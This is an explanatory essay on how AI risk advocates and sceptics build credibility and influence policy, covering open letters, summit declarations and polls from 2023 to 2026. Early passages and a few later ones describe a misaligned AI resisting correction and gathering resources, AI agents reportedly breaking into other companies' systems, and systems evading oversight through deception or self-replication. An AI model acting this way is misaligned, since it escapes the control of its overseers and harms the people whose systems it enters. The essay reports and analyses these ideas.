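# How AI risk advocacy and scepticism shape credibility and influence on policy

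## Who argues about AI risk, and what credibility and influence mean

Since 2023, scientists, company heads, campaigners and politicians have argued publicly over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and what governments should do about it. In September 2026 the argument reached the United Nations Security Council, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading AI companies, urged member states to adopt international standards for AI development, according to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026). Both the people who warn about AI and those who doubt the warnings want to be believed, and want governments to act on their views.

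Safety advocates are people and groups who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that governments should act to prevent it. They worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The worst outcome they fear is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, AI gives many more people access to expert knowledge, for example of pathogens, and somebody builds a weapon or makes a terrible mistake. In the second, which gets more space in the literature, the AI system itself causes the catastrophe. Its developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so it ends up pursuing something else. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays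 switched on and gathers resources, so it resists correction, and if it is by then more capable than the people trying to correct it, they fail to stop it.

A mild version of the second route has already happened. Democracy Now! reported that in the months before the Security Council session, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other companies' systems.

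### Three groups of doubters

Swoboda and colleagues introduce the opposition by naming Timnit Gebru, a researcher and leading critic of the AI industry; Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute; and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. All three have objected to talk of extinction, but they would give a legislator very different advice. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, had already complained that the factions mostly promote their own outlook without acknowledging that others exist, and that lawmakers who miss the subtext may misjudge what is at stake.

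Capability sceptics doubt that AI is, or will soon be, powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe, or they expect its effects to come slowly. Mitchell takes the first view, and called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The best-known group takes the second. The word "sceptic" does not quite fit them, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that capability determines how fast AI's effects arrive, because people and organisations have to change before AI can change much else, and that takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They want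 policy to bring reformed institutions, better evidence about how fast AI is advancing, and above all resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm. They also observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share a picture of the future with its chief executives, since both expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle.

Present-harm critics want governments to regulate the harms AI already causes, and think talk of extinction draws attention away from them. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and weapons. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, has the fullest programme. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past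 the State Moratorium*, it calls for outright bans on the worst uses, testing before and throughout deployment, limits on the data companies may collect and reuse, and strong antitrust enforcement.

Opponents of regulation argue that safety rules would do more harm to innovation, competition or national strength than they would prevent. Analysts at two American think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, call the alarm about AI a "technopanic" in the latter's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue levelheadedly, but they object to inflated fear and the policy it produces. Opponents of regulation want few new rules, and in the United States they often want preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Their most powerful advocate has been Vice President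 J. D. Vance, who at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 rejected safety as the theme of such meetings.

A person's view of extinction risk does not reveal how much AI regulation they want. The policy writer Anton Leicht wants the safety movement to succeed, but in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written soon after the Paris summit, he advised safety advocates to stay away from broad state AI bills and even to consider distancing themselves from them, because each unpopular clause would use up political capital. The AI Now Institute, which is dismissive of extinction scenarios, has fought to preserve states' power to pass such bills. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) attacks a bill in Congress partly because the bill would preempt state, local and tribal authorities. AI Now's co-directors, Kak and Myers West, also want companies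 to demonstrate that products are safe before releasing them, a much heavier duty than the disclosure rules that some safety advocates have settled for.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, goes further than AI Now's list and wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Hostility to the companies led the left-wing magazine Current Affairs to a similar position, which it states in the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Present-harm critics also disagree among themselves. Gebru objects that company leaders are trying to escape liability under existing laws. Amba Kak of AI Now argued in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that liability comes too late, because fines and lawsuits follow the harm, and asked for rules aimed at the business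 model itself.

### Competence and honesty

A speaker's credibility depends on the audience. Hanimann et al. (2023) describe it as a quality that listeners ascribe to a source, with two parts that researchers have used since the psychologist Carl Hovland and his co-authors named them in 1953. These are expertise (competence), the ability to make valid claims, and trustworthiness (honesty), the audience's confidence that the source is truthful. Some scales add a third part, good will towards the listener, which *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* traces to Aristotle. In arguments about AI, doubts about good will mostly appear as doubts about honesty, because listeners who suspect that a speaker does not care about them start to wonder what the speaker stands to gain.

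A person can have expertise without being trustworthy. A textbook chapter, *The Dimensions of Credibility*, gives the example of an eyewitness to a car crash, who has expertise about that crash without ever having studied collisions. If the eyewitness was driving one of the cars, she knows better than anyone what happened, but she also has a reason to slant her account.

The head of an AI company who warns about AI is in that driver's position. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in September 2026 that there were plenty of reasons to be cynical about the chief executives but that they sincerely feared loss of control and even extinction. A week later, in an interview with the broadcaster Amy Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), Gebru gave the opposite account of the same people, saying that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were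 "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves. Gebru called the result regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. The disagreement is about motive, so more technical knowledge would not settle it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues more generally that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

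Critics who want to discredit a warning from outside the companies tend to question the competence of the people giving it. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticised a short clip of a speaker who went on to cite the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bender objected that many of the scientists who issue such warnings "aren't doing science anymore", and that the speaker had left out all those who disagree.

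Sceptics also have to seem both competent and honest. Clegg was on Meta's payroll when he dismissed predictions about AI as speculative. That doesn't make him wrong, but it gives listeners the same reason for caution as Amodei's shares in Anthropic. A university post doesn't guarantee a reputation for both qualities either. Audiences generally rate scientists as competent but often find them short on warmth, of which trustworthiness is a large part, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. A reputation for honesty is also easier to lose than one for competence. Leicht points out that in 2023 politicians saw safety experts as neutral guides to an unfamiliar technology. Two years later, an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly contested California safety bill.

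### From warning to law

Even a credible warning may not change policy. People have to hear it (attention), think it is true (belief), rank it high among their concerns (salience), and want a particular action from government (demand for policy). Officials then have to take that action (decision). Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

People who notice a warning about AI don't come to believe it if they take it for an advertisement, as Gebru does. Those who do believe it may still not treat it as a priority, which is easy to miss because polls on AI often report only belief. A voter may believe that AI could end in disaster and still choose a candidate because of rent. Leicht argued in early 2025 that people say yes to safety regulation when a pollster asks but leave AI safety out when asked to rank the issues they care about, so a politician gains little by acting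 on it. AI has since become an election issue, but catastrophic risk has not necessarily become one. After the midterm elections of November 2026, AI Now claimed that voters had rejected "the AI buildout" and chosen candidates who favour moratoria on data centres. If so, AI became a priority for voters because of electricity bills and land use, and safety advocates can't assume those votes were about extinction.

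Belief can also produce demands that advocates don't want. A government that accepts that AI will be enormously powerful may decide to build it first. In 2025, Leicht saw leaders who had partly woken up to AI's importance scrambling for their "place in the sun". Finally, demand can lead to a decision that changes little. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. AI Now fears a worse outcome, a federal law that requires some disclosure and forbids the states to ask for more. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, thinks historians will wonder why the world worried so much about AI and did so little to govern it. He argues that companies deliberately kept demand from producing legislation by offering ethics centres and safety research instead.

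Some decisions skip the middle of the chain, because an expert who persuades a minister in private needs neither public belief nor salience. Low-cost, technical measures can pass this way with support from both parties because few voters are watching. Leicht doubts that safety policy qualifies, since many of its demands cost money and, worse, lose politicians support because they clash with the push for deregulation and look like a Democratic cause. Still, because this route exists, advocates may have influenced policy even when poll numbers stayed flat.

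### Why influence is hard to prove

Influence is a change in what policymakers decide that would not have happened without the speaker. Measuring it would require comparing their actual decision with the one they would have made without the speaker, which no one can observe.

Britain in 2023 shows how hard it is to tell who influenced a policy. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founded an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. Leicht attributes the summit and the institute to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates, and counts both among the movement's best early successes. Mulgan cites the summit as a prime example of the low-impact initiatives that distract talented people who might otherwise be writing enforceable rules. In Mulgan's account, the companies shaped policy by keeping legislation off the agenda.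 The public record fits both accounts. It also fits a third, in which ChatGPT's release in November 2022 left governments looking for something to announce, and Sunak would have announced much the same if he had met different people.

Swoboda and colleagues find a similar problem in the present-harm critics' main charge, which they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused this. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. They add that more money might pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute,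 which campaigns on existential risk, and readers may weigh the paper accordingly. The logical point holds regardless, and it also applies to advocates, because a law that follows a warning may not have been caused by it.

Testimony cannot settle how much influence advocates have, because almost everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate it. Advocates need achievements to show their funders, and critics who call the warnings a distraction or a panic rely on the warnings having had an effect. Other evidence can narrow the possibilities, though each kind covers only part of the process by which advocacy might change policy. Researchers can compare drafts of a bill or similar bills in different states, or ask legislators' staff what they read and when. They can also randomly assign messages to individuals, but this measures effects on opinions, not laws.

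| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, speeches and news coverage | Attention: what speakers put before the public | Whether anyone believed it |
| Opinion polls | Belief, salience and stated demand for policy | What caused them |
| Experiments on framing (which aspect of a risk a message puts first) | The step from attention to belief or demand | Whether the effect lasts outside the experiment |
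| Experiments on the messenger effect (same content, different speaker) | Credibility, which helps turn attention into belief | Whether lawmakers respond as the public does |
| Studies of lawmakers and those who brief them | Attention, belief and priorities among the people who decide | How they finally vote, and why |
| Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts | No link directly; they test the speakers' competence | Whether audiences know or care about the record |
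| Legislative histories | Decision: what passed, failed or changed on the way | What would have passed without the advocates |
| The warnings by Anthropic staff in September 2026 | Several links in quick succession | Whether one episode is typical |
| Spending records and election results | Pressure on candidates, between demand and decision | Whether the money changed a vote |

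## How the language of the debate changed from 2023 to 2026

Two short documents from the spring of 2023 gave the debate much of its later vocabulary. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. They presented the dangers as a series of increasingly large questions, including whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate away "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and whether to build minds that might one day replace people. The last question was about "loss of control of our civilization", and the letter did not mention extinction.

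The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic content, outside audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Present-harm critics want several of the same things, and the letter's first reference is a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two co-authors. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three DeepMind researchers had also signed, but the institute's list of prominent signatories includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

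Ten weeks later the heads of all three companies, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which sounds more alarming. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories on 30 May, the day of its release.

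Between March and May, the stated risk became graver and the demands disappeared. The sentence commits nobody to anything, which probably explains why executives could sign it while still building the systems it warns about. In its preamble, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, gave the modest aim of making severe risks easier to discuss and creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge means that people not only agree but know that the others agree, which makes it safer to speak. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for more in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, calling for the level of effort that countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. He also told governments to confront the risk of extinction while they dealt with misuse and misinformation, so the people behind the sentence did not present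 the two as competing priorities.

### A blunt book and a broad coalition

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had never softened his message. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". In September 2025 he and the institute's president presented the same outlook to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They mean the title literally, if the builders use anything like current methods.

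Their argument starts from the fact that engineers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave. Training it to succeed also gives it something that works like wanting, in the way that a chess program acts as if it wants to win, but its goals may not be the ones its trainers intended. Evolution, similarly, favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around, and people fighting it would fare like "a cavalry regiment from 1825" against a modern army. Their proposed solution is an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

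Kraus finds this vivid but unproven. Engineers, unlike evolution, can stop the process, run tests and change course. Even a very intelligent system would have to get past security measures that people can tighten in advance. Job losses or attacks could also push governments to act before superintelligence arrives. Kraus still does not side with the sceptics, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

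Other safety advocates worried about the tone. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes two camps that each sincerely hold their position and also think their own style is better publicity. The moderates expect a cautious tone to keep academics, companies and officials talking to them. MIRI expects the public, sick of hedged statements, to respond to plain ones.

Five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute tried to combine a drastic demand with wide appeal in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Extinction, which had been the only item in 2023, now comes last in the introduction's list of worries, after "human economic obsolescence", freedom, civil liberties, dignity, control and national security.

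Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October of an open letter calling for a ban on AI superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated to that spring on the institute's website) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the signatories. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and put their number at over 50,000. The count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

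The demand for a prohibition reduced support from industry. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, but no head of a leading AI company appears among the signatories in Hardin's announcement. A prohibition would have stopped work that leading companies openly describe as their goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who did sign, insisted that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That was hard to tell from the word "prohibition" or from Bloomberg Law's headline.

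### Families, unions and company staff in 2026

In March 2026 a different mix of organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The Future of Life Institute and two groups that campaign on extinction, ControlAI and Pause AI, also endorsed it. The declaration's theme is keeping humans "in charge" of AI, which a teacher might apply to employers and software in schools and a safety advocate to superintelligence. The phrase is therefore useful for a coalition, but a legislator cannot tell from an endorsement which of these issues a group cares about.

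Safety advocates had long avoided this sort of appeal. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they used to work through researchers, executives and officials they could reach directly, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race to superintelligence. By the spring of 2026 some of the most committed had changed their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, and Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco the next month. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary audiences, told Transformer that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination", meaning that they should start with people's worries about their children or a nearby data centre. Leicht objects in the same article that a movement built on so many different grievances may end up with legislation that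 doesn't address extinction risk.

Heated language also carries risks. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted the words. The remark might have appealed to a crowd, but it was evidently too damaging for an organisation that depends on being credible to officials.

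The most cautious text of 2026 came from employees of AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 employee signatures at its launch on 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warn that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing progress, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

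Most signatories of the March 2023 pause letter were outside the leading companies. They told those companies to stop and complained that "unelected tech leaders" were making decisions for everyone. The company staff who signed in 2026 blamed competition for preventing any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked for help with that problem. News headlines blurred the difference between asking for a way to slow down and asking for a slowdown, as in Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). By September this difference mattered less, because Amodei was calling on AI firms to slow development, as Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported.

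One signatory, John Schulman, wrote that the July statement would help "establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute in 2025. If the organisers meant it, part of their intended audience was other experts and company staff, and a letter could succeed with them without changing the results of opinion polls.

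### What governments agreed to sign

While advocates' demands grew or became more specific, governments moved away from the subject of AI risk. The titles of the four large AI summits they held between 2023 and 2026 suggest this shift: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", so optimism was already part of the debate in 2023. But the 28 countries, including the United States and China, also acknowledged "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. They promised mainly to study the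 risks together and develop their own policies.

Governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 issued two texts on consecutive days, both included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a general declaration that treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described risks far more concretely than anyone had at the Bletchley summit. They wrote of systems that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight through "manipulation and deception" or by replicating themselves without permission. They also hoped to propose, before the Paris summit, the level at which such risks become severe.

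The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. Its title refers to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and its priorities are access, sustainability, work and a varied AI industry. It briefly acknowledges the safety work done at the earlier summits. Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vance rejected safety as the theme at the same summit.

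A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. They agreed on economic growth, access to computing, skills, science and energy efficiency. The passage closest to the earlier subject of AI risk concerns "security in AI systems" and recommends voluntary measures led by industry.

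| Summit text | Catastrophe | Loss of control | Safety | Opportunity | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | Yes, "issues of control" | Main subject | Yes, in the first sentence | No |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | No | No | One of three goals | Yes | No |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Not by name; "severe risks", including weapons | Yes, systems that evade oversight | One of three goals | Yes | No |
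| Paris, February 2025 | No | No | Brief | Main subject | Only as market concentration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No | No | No; "security" instead | Main subject | No |

The summit texts suggest that the focus widened beyond frontier risks between Seoul and Paris. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) places the change later, grouping Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that stressed frontier risks and crediting India with the wider view. Rivalry between companies and between states is central to the advocates' texts, from the "out-of-control race" of the pause letter to the "competitive pressure" of the July 2026 statement. The last column shows that governments did not mention it in anything they signed together, even though they were racing each other.

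In 2023, safety advocates could point to an international text with the word "catastrophic" in it, and the later summits produced nothing as strong. This does not establish that governments stopped believing AI could cause a catastrophe. The host of a summit chooses its theme, and a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all accept will leave out whatever any of them dislikes. The American position changed with the presidency as well as with the evidence.

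### How the sceptics' position moved

The pause letter and the extinction statement soon met opposition from accelerationists, people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The best-known is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023, he called it a "category error" to think that AI could decide to kill humanity, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He also treated "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as different names for one campaign against technology, grouping safety advocates with critics of AI's present harms.

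By 2026 Andreessen was attacking the advocates' honesty. Transformer quotes him dismissing efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". The essays of 2023 had mostly challenged the advocates' competence, arguing that they were wrong about machines. A listener can accept the newer charge without following any argument about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, presented "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about policy in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mainly distinguished between developing an AI method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Because each step can only happen so fast, they expected the large economic and social effects to take decades. They regarded the usual concept of superintelligence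 as "incoherent" and rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves explosively. They argued that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, since the real dangers would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

The first visible qualification came in July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

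In November Kapoor and colleagues made it the first item on the research agenda of a new nonprofit. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, and they plan regular tests of whether AI agents can also carry out open-ended research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Their position has changed in that they now treat something they once set aside as a question that experiments could answer against them, but they still do not believe that a takeoff is imminent.

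Much else did not change. The 2025 essay already compared AI to "transformative" technologies such as electricity, so the use of that word in 2026 did not mark a change of view. Kapoor and colleagues proposed resilience as the answer to catastrophic risk in both years. They now add that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", which resembles the "option to buy time" in the company employees' statement. But they are referring to limits on how society adopts AI, whereas the employees wanted the means to slow the research itself. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat slowing research as the main way to keep society safe.

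Other sceptics did not follow them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. In May 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi traced the idea of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s. Writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they called it "a scandal" that this idea still shaped debate. In late 2026 it would have been accurate to tell a legislator that one influential group of sceptics had changed its view, but not that sceptics in general had.

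### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" predates the debate about AI. In the 2000s, members of online forums used it for people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. In *AI Risks* (autumn 2023), Schneier and Nathan Sanders called the factions "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. The Economist described the affair as a split between "doomers", who feared extinction and wanted stricter regulation, and "boomers", who stressed progress.

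Opponents of regulation then began using the label in government. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote online that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no single company's model had improved itself and left the others behind. By then the word could apply to anyone who had warned of rapid progress, not only to people who expected disaster.

Some people described as "doomers" have tried to get rid of the label. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official who signed the superintelligence statement, objected in Hardin's announcement to framing the discussion as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists". Writers sympathetic to safety still use the word. Transformer, for example, applies it, in quotation marks, to the writing that inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

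The label "doomer" covers people with very different beliefs. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Someone who signed the 2023 extinction statement needed only to believe that the risk was large enough to deserve attention, and could be optimistic about everything else. The label also describes a temperament, so an opponent can use it to make a speaker seem less competent without saying which claim is mistaken.

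### What word counts can and cannot measure

Close reading leaves room for selective quotation, so researchers also count themes across large collections of text. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, covers 5,846 articles that mention AI, published by the most visited open-access English-language news publishers in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers analysed more than 49,000 sentences using frame semantics, a method that sorts sentences by the kind of situation their words evoke. Media attention rose tenfold after the launch. Experts and political leaders took up more of the coverage, and journalists linked AI more closely with dangers and risks.

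This is good evidence that the public conversation changed, and roughly when, but it cannot show how much of the change advocates caused. The second half of the period, from the end of November 2022 to the end of May 2023, included ChatGPT's rise, the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter. Any of these could have led an editor to commission a story about danger.

The summit texts are short enough to count words by hand, but the counts can mislead. The word "risk", in any form, occurs more than 15 times in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the New Delhi one, where "voluntary" occurs ten times. That fits the shift in subject. But in Seoul, the leaders' declaration uses "risk" four times and the ministers' statement uses it more than 20 times, even though every government behind the declaration also signed the statement a day later. The counts differ because the declaration was ceremonial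 and the statement was a working document, not because the governments had become more worried.

Searching for a fixed phrase creates another problem, because it can miss concerns expressed in other words. "Loss of control" appears in none of the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts, so a simple search would score them all at zero, although the Bletchley signatories wrote of "issues of control" and the Seoul ministers described systems that copy themselves without permission. Using a count of "doomer" to measure alarm would overstate it, because the total would include officials such as Sacks who use the word to mock the idea.

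## What opinion polls show about belief, priority and trust

Many American voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not treat it as a priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely, while 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

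That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and also ranked AI in their top two issues. About one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but voters who thought AI would probably end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

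Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

Some of the 27 per cent may also not believe it very firmly. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine causes was to wipe out humanity. AI came seventh, with 44 per cent calling it at least somewhat likely, compared with 70 per cent for nuclear weapons. But 25 per cent said the same of an alien invasion. People can agree with a pollster that something might end the world without giving anything up, whereas a voter choosing only two issues has to leave others out.

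### Concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off

The Pew Research Center runs the best long series on how Americans feel about AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. For the latest round, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew interviewed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. The age figures come from Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

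| Survey | More excited (%) | More concerned (%) | More concerned, ages 18–29 (%) | More concerned, ages 50–64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 points in about eight months and has barely changed since. Pew described AI differently in 2021, but its December 2022 survey already used the current description, so the change in wording does not explain the rise.

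Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. These changes cancel out, so the total has stayed flat. A safety advocate who looked only at the total would miss them and might conclude that three years of argument had changed nobody's mind.

Opinion looks less steady in another series, Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The two series agree about young adults, though. In Gallup's, the share among adults under 30 rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

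Neither question mentions catastrophe, so someone who worries about homework, deepfakes or a job interview run by software will also answer "more concerned". Jobs are an obvious possible source of concern, since Pew found that the share of respondents expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years grew from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026.

### Did fear of losing control collapse?

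For extinction itself, the closest thing to a trend comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. By 20 November that year YouGov found 43 per cent among 1,989 adults. The low point came in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, when the figure was 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

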